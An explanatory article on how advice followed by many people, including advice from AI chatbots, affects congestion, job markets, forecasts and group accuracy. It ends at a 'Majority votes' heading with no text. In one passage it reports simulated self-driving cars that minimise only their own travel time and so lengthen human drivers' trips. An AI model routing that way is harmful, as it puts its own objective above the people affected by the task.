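# How AI advice followed by many people changes markets, opinion and crowds

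## What an aggregate effect of advice is

Advice affects the person who follows it and, once enough people follow it, the group they belong to. The two effects can differ in size and even in direction. For example, a detour that saves one driver ten minutes may save no one any time once every driver takes it. Economists knew about this problem long before chatbots existed, from work on traffic, fishing grounds and voting. It matters more now because so many people ask the same source. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this change as centralization, because a handful of AI models now do work that many different consultants used to do.

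A lottery drawing shows the problem on a small scale. On March 30, 2005, 110 players of Powerball, a lottery then sold in 29 American states, won second prize with the same set of numbers. Officials had expected four or five winners and at first suspected a scam, according to HeraldNet's *Cookies’ fortunes pay off for lucky 110*. The numbers came from fortune cookies made by one factory in Queens, which produced four million a day. CBS News' *Lottery Fortune As Cookie Crumbles* reports 89 prizes of $100,000 and 21 of $500,000, which total $19.4 million. The larger prizes went to players who had paid an extra dollar for a multiplier.

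None of the 110 lost anything to the other 109, because second prize was a fixed sum. Jackpot winners, however, had to divide the prize. The cookie had five numbers right and the sixth wrong. According to CBS News, only one ticket had all six, and the Tennessee family who had bought it won the whole $25.5 million. If the cookie's sixth number had also been right, 111 tickets would have shared that sum, at about $230,000 each. A set of numbers has the same chance of coming up however many people play it, but the value of the tip depended on how many others had it and on the payout rule. According to ChanceWiki's *The powerball lottery suspects fraud, but it's the Fortune Cookies*, small print on the ticket allowed officials to turn second prize into a shared pool too, but they decided against it.

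People now make the same request to chatbots. Journal du Net's *Peut-on gagner au Loto grâce à ChatGPT ?* (2026) reports that a Michigan woman won $100,000 in September 2025 with Powerball numbers from ChatGPT. She had no way to know how many other people had received the same numbers.

### The two effects in one notation

Let s be the adoption share, the fraction of a group that follows the adviser, from 0 to 1. Write V1(s) for the average outcome of those who follow the advice at that share and V0(s) for the average outcome of those who do not. The average over the whole group is then

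W(s) = sV1(s) + (1 − s)V0(s).

The individual effect, V1(s) − V0(s), is what one person gains by following the advice while everybody else carries on as before. (In a large group, one person's switch hardly changes s.) The aggregate effect is the change in W when s changes. For example, it is W(1) − W(0) if a whole population goes from ignoring the advice to following it.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew this picture in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), with one payoff curve for each of two choices and a dotted line for the average. The first example in his title came from professional hockey, where players went without helmets even after one suffered a terrible head injury. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and one player said he left his off "because the other guys don't".

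Suppose an adviser tells each player to leave the helmet off. In this invented example, a season is worth 10 to a player when everybody wears a helmet. Playing bareheaded gives him an edge worth 4 against opponents in helmets, who lose what he gains, but the added risk of injury lowers the season's value to him by 3. If a share s of the league plays bareheaded, a follower has his edge against the remaining 1 − s, so V1(s) = 10 + 4(1 − s) − 3 = 11 − 4s. A player in a helmet is at a disadvantage against the share s, so V0(s) = 10 − 4s. The average across the league is W(s) = 10 − 3s.

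| Adoption share s | Followers, V1 | Non-followers, V0 | Everyone, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

(At s = 0 the V1 entry is what the first follower would get, and at s = 1 the V0 entry is what the last holdout would get.)

In every row, a player who takes the advice ends up 1 better off than if he had refused. But when the whole league takes it, everyone falls from 10 to 7, because no players in helmets are left to have an edge over, and the injuries remain.

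This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the two-person original, each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In Schelling's version for a crowd, one choice is likewise best for each person regardless of what the rest do. Everyone is better off the more of the others avoid that choice, and if all of them make it, they are worse off than if all avoid it. Schelling also asked how many people have to hold out together before they do better than they would if nobody held out. In the hockey example, it takes a little over a quarter of the league, because once s drops below 0.75, a player in a helmet gets more than the 7 he would get with everybody bareheaded. He still gets 1 less than the bareheaded players around him, and has reason to resent them.

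Three terms from economics describe what went wrong. An externality is a gain or loss that one person's choice imposes on others and that the chooser does not take into account. In a league of 100, one more bareheaded player gains 1 for himself and costs the league about 4, spread thinly over everybody. A little calculus separates the two parts:

W′(s) = [V1(s) − V0(s)] + [sV1′(s) + (1 − s)V0′(s)],

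where the prime marks a rate of change as s grows. The first bracket is the gain to the person who switches, here 1. The second is the externality, here −4, and the sum is −3. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice; here that means s = 1, everyone bareheaded. The social optimum is the pattern of choices with the best total outcome, here s = 0. Neither has to sit at an end of the scale. Schelling sketched a scheme for rationing car journeys in which the best total came with about three-quarters of drivers taking part, and where the V1 and V0 curves cross, an equilibrium can lie at the crossing.

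If playing bareheaded carried no risk of injury, W would stay at 10 for every s, and the advice would only move winnings from those who ignored it to those who followed it. The individual effect would rise to 4, but the aggregate effect would be zero. By contrast, each person who follows advice to get vaccinated against an infectious disease also protects some who do not, so V0 rises with s and the group gains more than the followers' own benefit.

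W depends on who counts as the group. The cookie benefited 110 players but cost the lottery association millions that it had not planned to pay out. W also misses group outcomes that are not an average of anything the members experience. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts the findings of 144 articles by the level at which researchers measured them. It treats inequality and polarisation as properties of the whole system only. Diversity exists at several levels, so each shopper can buy a wider range of goods while shoppers as a group buy a narrower one. For such outcomes, the aggregate effect is the change in the group measure as s changes.

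### Five routes from advice to a group outcome

The hockey example involves one mechanism, a contest for advantage. Advice can affect the group's outcome in at least five ways, and a single piece of advice may do so in several ways at once.

- People compete for the same thing. A road, a vacancy or a quiet beach is worth less to each person as more people choose it, which economists call congestion. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, give the example of navigation services, whose directions make sense for one driver and may cause chaos when too many drivers get them.
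- People make the same mistake. When a thousand people guess separately, their errors partly cancel. When they all take the guess from one source, the errors are correlated and averaging does not remove them.
- People stop gathering evidence. Someone who trusts the adviser no longer tries the unknown restaurant or writes the review, and everyone who would have learned from it loses a little. The adviser can lose as well, since Pedreschi and colleagues describe a loop in which users' choices become the data for training the next version of the system.
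- Other parties change their prices. Sellers respond to what buyers have learned, or take pricing advice themselves. People who never consult an adviser pay the new prices too, so V0 moves along with V1.
- Small shifts add up. If an answer moves one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other, and always in the same direction, no voter's friends will notice anything, but the margin between the candidates changes by a full percentage point.

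### Advice and its neighbours

Advice here means a recommendation that a person receives and then decides whether to follow. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without recommending an option, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they object. It doesn't forbid any option or change its cost much. Nudges reach people who didn't ask for them, whereas people who take advice have usually asked for it and have often explained their circumstances first. The distinction is sometimes unclear, as when an app lists one route at the top and some drivers take that as a recommendation while others just tap the first line.

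Imitation also makes people act alike, but it spreads from person to person, and imitators can see the crowd they are joining, as a diner does when picking a busy restaurant. People who follow the same adviser can all act at once without seeing each other. Schelling thought this kind of visibility mattered a great deal. His examples were snow tyres, whose numbers anyone who looks can estimate, and vaccinations, which stay hidden unless people roll up their sleeves. The use of a chatbot's advice is hidden in the same way, so the user cannot observe s or allow for it.

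The company that runs the service is better placed to see the aggregate effect of its advice. Pedreschi and colleagues compare AI recommenders with older sources of suggestions, such as a librarian or a friend. One difference they stress is that platforms record both the suggestions and the choices people then make. A chatbot's record is probably less complete, because users often act on the advice elsewhere.

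When an AI agent books a flight or places an order without asking, the person has no chance to decline. The resulting crowding may look the same from outside as crowding caused by people following advice. But a remedy that gives people a reason to follow or ignore a recommendation can't work here, because no person is deciding whether to follow it.

### How many people ask

Good figures on advice-seeking are scarce, and the best ones come from OpenAI, reporting on its own product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, but doesn't say over what period. A year earlier, OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users, about 10% of the world's adults (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The growth in users also understates the growth in reliance, because users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing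 up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

How much of this use is advice depends on the definition. Chatterji and colleagues ran automated classifiers over a large sample of messages from personal accounts and labelled 49% of them "asking", 40% "doing" (the user wants a text, some code or another product) and 11% "expressing". OpenAI (2026), in a February report on its usage data, defines asking as seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. That includes many plain factual questions, so 49% is too high a figure for advice alone. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by United Nations University, reports that a narrower category, practical guidance tailored to the user, made up around 29% of use. About 10 points of that was tutoring, which leaves about 19%. People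 sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the shares of 19% and 49% give a range of roughly 500 million to 1.3 billion requests a day.

Those shares are more than a year old, but OpenAI's August 2026 release still lists practical guidance among the leading uses. In that release, asking is still the largest category outside work, though at work people mostly want the chatbot to produce something.

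The share s is specific to each market, so none of these numbers measures it. For a road, s is the share of this morning's drivers who follow the same service. For a vacancy, it is the share of applicants who asked the same model where to apply. A service with a billion users worldwide can have a tiny s in one market and an s close to 1 in another.

### Why an ordinary trial misses the aggregate effect

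The standard test of advice is a randomized trial, in which researchers give the advice to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves. Online platforms routinely use such trials to choose between versions of a recommender. The comparison measures V1(s) − V0(s) at whatever s the trial creates. In the hockey league, with half the players bareheaded, it would show 9 against 8, and the advice would look helpful. But the league's average would have dropped from 10 to 8.5. The trial cannot detect this drop because the players in the control group are worse off too.

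The comparison relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that one person's outcome not depend on what other people received. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that trials of recommenders may well violate it, because in a complex social system the treated users' choices always affect the control group. A very small trial avoids this problem, but its result holds only for s close to 0. If a single player in the league goes bareheaded, the rest still get 10 and the measured gain of 1 is correct, but the trial does not show that W(1) is 7.

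Researchers can find the missing quantities by randomizing twice. They first randomly assign each region a share of people to treat, for example none, half or all, and then randomly pick the individuals within each region. A region where nobody gets the advice supplies the baseline that the ordinary trial lacks. If leagues stood in for regions, the helmeted players in a half-treated league would score 8 against a baseline of 10, so the advice would lower bystanders' scores by 2. The bareheaded players would score 9, so even they would be worse off than if nobody had been advised. The average of 8.5 gives W(0.5) − W(0) = −1.5 directly. A Danish trial of job-search advice, described in the next section, varied the treated share in this way.

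The design needs regions that are fairly self-contained, so that effects in one don't spread to others. It also needs many regions, because each counts as only one observation of how W changes with s. A national stock exchange or a presidential election provides only one observation. In such cases researchers often use simulation, as they also do for city traffic. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a study by Cornacchia and others in which simulated navigation services increased travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once adoption passed a threshold. A simulation can set s to any value, but its results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how drivers behave.

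## Advice about scarce things: when followers crowd each other out

Suppose everyone in a town drives to work by one of two roads. The motorway always takes 60 minutes, however many people use it. The back road takes 20 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, so the trip takes 20 minutes when the road is empty and 60 when the whole town uses it. The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar pair of roads in 1920.

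At first only 30% of drivers know the back road, and all of them take it. Their trip lasts 20 + 40 × 0.3 = 32 minutes. The other 70% spend 60 minutes on the motorway, so the average trip takes 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 60 = 51.6 minutes.

Now an app begins to recommend the back road. The first driver to follow it gets to work in 32 minutes instead of 60. Later followers save less, but they all save something, because the back road is faster as long as x is below 1. Drivers have a reason to keep switching until all of them are on the back road and it takes 60 minutes, the same as the motorway. That is the equilibrium. Along the way, the average trip is

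T(x) = x(20 + 40x) + 60(1 − x) = 60 − 40x(1 − x).

| Share on back road, x | Back road (min) | Average trip (min) | Next driver to switch saves (min) | Others lose, in total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 51.6 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 51.6 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 56.4 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The last column is the externality, the total time that one more car on the back road adds to the trips of the drivers already there. In a town of 1,000 drivers, each of them loses 0.04 minutes, which comes to 40x minutes in all. The average trip gets shorter as long as a new follower saves more time than the others lose. The two are equal at x = 0.5, where the average reaches its minimum of 50 minutes, the social optimum. Beyond that point, each new follower still saves time, but the others lose more in total. At x = 0.7 the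 average is back to 51.6 minutes, where it was before the app existed, and at x = 1 it is 8.4 minutes longer than that.

The drivers who already knew the back road bear all of that final loss. Their trip goes from 32 minutes to 60, while the newcomers still take 60 minutes, as they did on the motorway. Even at the optimum, the original users lose 8 minutes each, though the newcomers gain more.

If the app's followers are a random cross-section of the town, and everyone else drives as before, then x = 0.3 + 0.7s, where s is the adoption share. The advice does the most good when about 29% of drivers follow it, and the benefit is gone by 57%. In the hockey example every extra follower lowered the average, but here the early followers use road space that would otherwise go unused. For x to stop at 0.5, something has to keep half the drivers on the motorway, such as a toll or an app that sends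 different drivers different ways. Later sections cover both for these two roads.

### When learning of a road makes a driver slower

In the two-road town, nobody who receives the advice ends up slower than before, but on other networks recipients can. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, name this effect after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, give his original numbers, which apply equally to an existing road that drivers have only just discovered.

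Six cars travel between the same two points by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a short road, which takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a long road, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per car. The short road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. With three cars on each route, everyone takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. A link between the two halfway points takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute per car, and a driver who knows about it can use both short roads and skip both long ones.

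One northern driver learns of the link and takes it. The new trip takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, 2 less than before. But there are now four cars on the southern short road, so the southern drivers take 93 minutes. One of them also learns of the link and switches, which cuts that driver's trip to 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes. Now there are two cars on each of the three routes, and all six drivers take 92 minutes. The two who use the link are 9 minutes slower than before either learned of it, but if one of them went back to the old route, that trip would take 93 minutes.

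In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads and takes the quickest route it knows. The paradox occurs when a group learns of more roads and its own travel time rises in the new equilibrium. They prove that this cannot happen on a network made of blocks joined end to end if every route through a block includes a stretch that no other route through that block uses. The motorway and the back road meet this condition, but Braess's network does not, because drivers could also cross its link from south to north. Once that route is counted, every stretch of the two original routes is also part of another route.

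These networks are safe because informed drivers can always go back. When they leave one part of the network for another, traffic in the part they left goes down, so in a safe network at least one whole route there must have less traffic than before. They still know that route, so they can't be stuck with a worse one.

On any network outside this class, some set of travel times produces the paradox. Few real networks fall inside it, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. The theorem doesn't establish how often real roads have the travel times that produce it. They also show that unequal knowledge doesn't make the worst case any worse than in the standard model, where everyone knows every road. If travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, the average trip takes at most a third longer than the best average possible given what drivers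 know. In the two-road town it takes a fifth longer, 60 minutes instead of 50.

Better traffic information may not keep drivers out of the trap. Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated Braess's network with individual cars, whose drivers relied either on memories of their own trips or on predictions like those of a phone app. Both kinds of information led the drivers into the slow equilibrium. This makes sense, since the app gives each driver the quickest route at that moment, and such choices lead to the slow equilibrium. When there were few cars, though, the link made everyone faster.

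### Navigation services at rising adoption

Real cities have far more routes than this. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They got directions from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and varied the share of cars following them from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The remaining cars took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge of the city.

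In light traffic, the services mostly helped, and the benefit usually grew as more drivers followed them. When every driver did, carbon dioxide emissions per car were 2 to 5% lower in Florence and 7 to 11% lower in Milan than when nobody did. In Rome, however, three of the six services raised emissions by 1 to 2.4%.

In heavy traffic the pattern often looked like the two-road example. In Rome, Bing Maps helped most when 20% of drivers used it, and Google Maps at 40%. At high enough shares, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no navigation, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. In Florence the best share was 70 to 80%. But in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19 to 22% when every driver followed them. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the services moved cars onto major roads with room to spare in Milan, but onto roads that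 were already busy in Rome.

At full adoption, the number of different road segments the cars used fell by 4 to 14%, depending on the city and the service. But concentration alone did no harm. On an artificial grid where all cars had the same start and destination, routes converged and emissions kept falling. The benefit levelled off only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first.

It is hard to tell from this study how large the effect would be on real streets. Cornacchia and colleagues measured emissions, not travel time, and they asked the services for routes on future dates, so the directions reflected typical traffic. A live service can detect a jam that its own users are causing and send later drivers elsewhere, which would reduce the effect. The researchers instead expect that their study understates the effect, because services and drivers keep adapting to each other and this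 feedback could make routes converge further.

Google's own estimate is more favourable. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic. Drivers who followed Google Maps saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and those whose route changed saved 12.5%. The researchers compared the same cars with and without navigation, so these figures include any delays that followers caused each other, but they leave out any change in other drivers' travel times.

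In the two-road town, this omission would matter a lot. If the app moves x from 0.3 to 0.5, the drivers who switch save a third of their travel time, but the average for the whole town falls by only 3% because the original users of the back road are slower than before. Arora and colleagues also expected larger savings in emissions once normal traffic returned. In the Italian simulations, this held for Milan, but it held for Rome only up to a point.

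*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) reports simulations of self-driving cars sharing the roads with human drivers in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. When each self-driving car minimised its own travel time, human drivers' trips took longer than before the cars were introduced, at every share of self-driving cars tested. Routing the cars to also take some account of other people's travel time reduced human drivers' travel times and slightly reduced the cars' own.

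### The Danish job-search trial

Job vacancies get crowded too. The evidence comes from *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022), which reports a trial with all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on March 17, 2019. Recipients have to log in to the public job site at least once a week, and the researchers changed what they saw there. One group saw how many vacancies there were within 50 km in the occupations they had listed. A second group saw up to three alternative occupations that unemployed people from the same line of work had often moved into. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

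The researchers randomized twice, as the previous section described. Nobody received advice in 10 of the 98 municipalities, while 60% of job seekers received it in 44 and 90% received it in the other 44. Since people also look for work in the next town, the researchers then calculated the share of advised job seekers across each person's own and neighbouring municipalities, which ranged from 10% to 91%.

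Where that share was below half, people who saw either the vacancy counts or the alternative occupations worked about 9.5% more hours over the following year than the control group and earned 8.5 to 8.7% more. Seeing both was no better than seeing one. Where the share was between 50% and 75%, only the vacancy counts helped, and they raised earnings by 2.1%. Above 75%, advised job seekers did no better than the control group.

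An ordinary trial would have missed most of this. When the researchers ignored the regional shares and compared advised with unadvised people, advice about alternative occupations had no clear effect on earnings after a year, while vacancy counts raised earnings by 1.9%. A ministry with only those results might have dropped the advice about occupations and given everyone the vacancy counts.

Data on job applications suggest why the gains disappeared. When few people nearby received advice, the recipients applied to occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than the control group faced. This advantage went away as the share of people receiving advice rose. People with similar profiles had received similar advice, so they were competing with each other again in the new occupations.

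People who received no advice earned slightly more where more people were advised, by about 0.5% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share advised, though this could be chance. Some of their competitors had moved to other occupations. In the two-road town, by contrast, followers crowd onto a road that other people were already using. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, by Gautier, Muller and colleagues, describes an earlier Danish programme for unemployed workers that also had a different result. Non-participants in the regions with that programme found jobs more slowly after it began. Whether advice harms people who don't receive it seems to depend on whether it increases or reduces the competition they face.

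The estimates of Altmann and colleagues make it possible to draw a rough curve for the whole group. Take the advice about alternative occupations and measure earnings in kroner a year, relative to a place where nobody is advised. On the researchers' straight-line estimates, an advised person gains 18,400 − 18,300s and an unadvised person gains 7,900s. The average gain over everyone is then

s(18,400 − 18,300s) + (1 − s)7,900s = 26,300s − 26,200s².

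This is largest when half of job seekers receive advice, at about 6,600 kroner or 4.5% of average earnings, and it is close to zero when all of them do. The example of the two roads follows the same pattern. If nobody had known the back road at the start, the app would save the town an average of 40x(1 − x) minutes, which is highest at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 1. The match is this close partly by luck, because the estimates have wide margins and s counts people who received any of the three kinds of advice. The researchers conclude that it seems best to advise only some of the unemployed, and they suggest choosing those who gain most. Suggesting alternative occupations, for example, mainly helped people whose own occupations had few vacancies.

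The size of the gains is open to doubt. The advice shifted applications very little on average. People who saw alternative occupations sent 27.1% of their applications to occupations of the recommended kind, against 26.5% in the control group, and it isn't obvious how so small a change could raise earnings by more than 8%. The researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor puts the gains at "more than 5%". The trial is still a discussion paper, and C-BEAM's *the direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a project page from the research group of one of its authors, lists no journal version. However, the regional pattern is unlikely to come from earlier differences between regions, because the later shares of advice did not predict how people unemployed in the same regions a year earlier had fared.

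A second Danish trial, repeating the first, may settle some of this. Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon (2024) registered it in *The more, the better?*, with about 80,000 job seekers and either 30% or 75% of those in a municipality receiving advice. It was due to run until June 2025, but the registry entry has no results yet. In Britain, Belot, Kircher and Muller found in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* that automatic suggestions of other occupations helped long-term unemployed people find stable jobs. They compared advised with unadvised individuals, so their result supports only the left-hand end of the Danish curve.

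### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The Danish job site didn't show users how many other people had received the same advice. An obvious fix is to tell them, just as a navigation app could warn drivers that many others are about to take the road it suggests. But such a warning is a forecast of how people will react to the advice, and they will react to the forecast too. If it deters enough drivers, the road will be empty and the forecast will be wrong.

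Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied economic forecasts, such as forecasts of prices. Simon studied elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. The same argument applies to roads. Let f be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will take a certain road, and let R(f) be the share who take it after hearing the forecast. For the forecast to come true, the forecaster needs a value of f for which R(f) = f.

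Suppose the share of drivers who turn up is R(f) = 0.9 − 0.5f, so fewer come when the forecast f is higher. A forecast of 30% brings 75% of drivers, a forecast of 90% brings 45%, and a forecast of 60% brings exactly 60%. A forecast that matches the turnout exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. The response can't be below the forecast at f = 0 or above it at f = 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

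The argument assumes a lot about the forecaster, who must know R and publish before it changes. It also assumes that people differ enough for R to be smooth. If two roads are identical and all drivers reason the same way, everybody avoids a road forecast to carry more than half the traffic and takes one forecast to carry less. R then jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, and only a forecast of an even split could come true. That would require drivers who see no difference between the roads to divide evenly by chance.

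A forecast that comes true can also describe a bad outcome. Once everybody in the two-road town knows both roads, if an app forecasts that 50% of drivers will take the back road, everyone will take it, expecting a 40-minute trip instead of 60 minutes on the other road. The only forecast that remains correct once published is that all drivers will take the back road and the trip will take 60 minutes, which is 10 minutes worse than the optimum. When a forecast encourages what it predicts, as in a bank run, several different forecasts might each come true if published.

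### A warning to AI agents and to people

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests what a forecast of this kind does in practice. In the experiment's game, a trip on either of two identical roads takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. Trips take 60 minutes if drivers split evenly, and close to 100 on a road that nearly everyone takes. Fifty AI agents, each a separate copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, chose a road once a day for 60 days. Each agent had access to its own recent choices and trip times. The researchers varied only the message that all the agents received each day.

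| Daily message | Average trip (min) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 |

With no message, nearly all the agents left the slower road every day and jammed the other one. The tip alone brought them close to an even split. When the tip came with one more sentence, warning of a rush to the emptier road, about 96% of the agents settled on a single road and stayed there. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95 minutes, and any agent that switched alone would have needed 26. But the warning, repeated every day, kept nearly all of them from switching, even when the game ran to day 100.

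The effect varied between models. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before it answered, the average trip with the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But reasoning did not prevent crowding in every model. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received the tip without the warning.

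People did much better. The researchers recruited 240 participants, who played in groups of 20 and earned more if their trips were short. Groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. The participants were not random in their choices. Some regularly took the road in the tip and others regularly avoided it, and these habits lasted from the first half of the game to the second. They roughly cancelled out, so that 51% followed the tip on average. (No group of people saw the tip without the warning, so the experiment can't show what the extra sentence did to them.)

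An adviser can also create differences on purpose by giving people different information. When the researchers gave the warning to some agents and yesterday's times to the rest, travel time fell and then rose as more agents received the warning. In groups of 20, it was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, it was lowest with 12 warned. Of the mixtures they tried, warning about a quarter of the agents worked best. The ideal share is a little higher by a simple calculation. About 70% of the agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road, against 4% of those that saw the warning. If w is the warned share, an even split between the roads requires 0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.5, which gives w = 0.3.

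Crowding can happen without any forecast. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same three researchers had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one set of runs, nine jobs were left in the last round. One server had just recovered from a failure and had room for six, and the other had room for two. In each of 24 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that saw proof of the recovery all chose the recovered server, so only six jobs got through when eight could have. Each agent was right to believe the proof, but with all the others at the recovered server, its job had a two-in-three chance of succeeding there and would have been certain to succeed at the other.

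### From agents to advised people

The human groups stayed balanced because each person decided what the warning meant. Someone who asks a chatbot which road to take lets it interpret the traffic report for them. If many people do this and the chatbot uses the same report for all of them, they may move together, as the agents did.

In a further experiment, Ezaki and colleagues put people and agents in the same groups of 20, all with the tip and the warning. Each agent can stand for a driver who always does what the chatbot recommends, so 5, 10 or 15 agents correspond to adoption shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With 5 or 10 agents, the group's average trip took about 61 or 62 minutes, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, too few people were left to fill that road, and the average rose to 71 minutes, with the agents' trips taking 80 minutes and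 the people's 44. Here the people who decided for themselves benefited from the followers' choices while the followers lost time, whereas in the two-road town the followers gained and left drivers who already knew the back road worse off.

Real followers would probably not put up with this for long on a daily commute. In the mixed groups, people changed roads after 73% of slow days, whereas warned agents in the all-agent groups did so after only 3%. People who were late every morning would start to ignore the chatbot, which would lower s and relieve the congestion. Their reasons for travelling and the words they used to describe their trips would also differ, so the chatbot's answers would vary more than in the game, where all agents had nearly the same instructions. Those instructions also told every agent to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance.

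These corrections are weaker when people make a decision only once or get slow feedback on it. A driver learns within the hour that the road was full, but a job applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether 20 or 200 others got the same advice, and so has less reason to stop asking the source that gave it.

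## Shared errors: why better individual advice can make the group less accurate

Crowding happens only when something is scarce. Sharing an adviser can harm a group even without scarcity if the result depends on combining many people's judgements, as in elections, markets and forecasting contests.

Suppose 1,000 people each estimate next year's inflation and a newspaper publishes the average. Each estimate is typically off by 1 percentage point, and one person's error is unrelated to another's. Most of the errors cancel, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds, so the average is off by only about 0.03 points. Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot first, and its advice halves each person's typical error to 0.5 points. When the chatbot's estimate is too high, nearly everyone's is too high, so the average is typically off by 0.45 points.

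### The variance of an average

Let v be the variance of one person's error, which is the average of its square if errors are as often too high as too low. Let r be the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The error of the average is the sum of N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum gives N terms in which an error is multiplied by itself, each worth v on average, and N(N − 1) terms in which it is multiplied by someone else's, each worth rv. The variance of the average is therefore

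[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v(r + (1 − r)/N).

As N grows, the part with N in it shrinks to nothing, but rv remains. Before the chatbot, v = 1 and r = 0, so the variance of the average is 1/1,000 = 0.001. The chatbot cuts v to 0.25, but suppose it raises r to 0.8. The variance is then 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.2/1,000), or about 0.20, which is 200 times larger. (The typical errors above are the square roots of these variances.)

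A group of N advised people does as well as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent people of the same individual accuracy, and this number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.8, a thousand advised people do as well as 1.25 independent people.

The group loses accuracy even when few people ask the chatbot. If a share s of the 1,000 people ask it, the variance of the group's average is 0.2s² + (1 − 0.95s)/1,000.

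| Adoption share s | Error variance of a typical person | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In every row, the advice helps people who use only their own estimate, say to plan a household budget. It harms people who rely on the group's average, but only if the group has five or more members. In a group of four, the average is more accurate when everyone asks the chatbot than when no one does.

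The example also understates the error of the unadvised group's average, because people without the chatbot read the same news and already share some errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. If that correlation is 0.1, the unadvised average has a variance of 0.10 and the chatbot only doubles it. If it is 0.3, the variance is 0.30 and the chatbot makes the average more accurate.

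How far advice raises r depends partly on how people use it. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Gao, 2024) summarises a mathematical model in which users of an AI system trade accuracy against effort. Users with ordinary needs accept the first answer to save time, while those with unusual needs describe theirs in detail. The results become more alike than if everyone had worked alone, and any bias in the system spreads to the whole population. People keep r lower when they add what they know about their own case, and in the model, making it easier to do so preserves some of the variety in the results.

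### Majority votes

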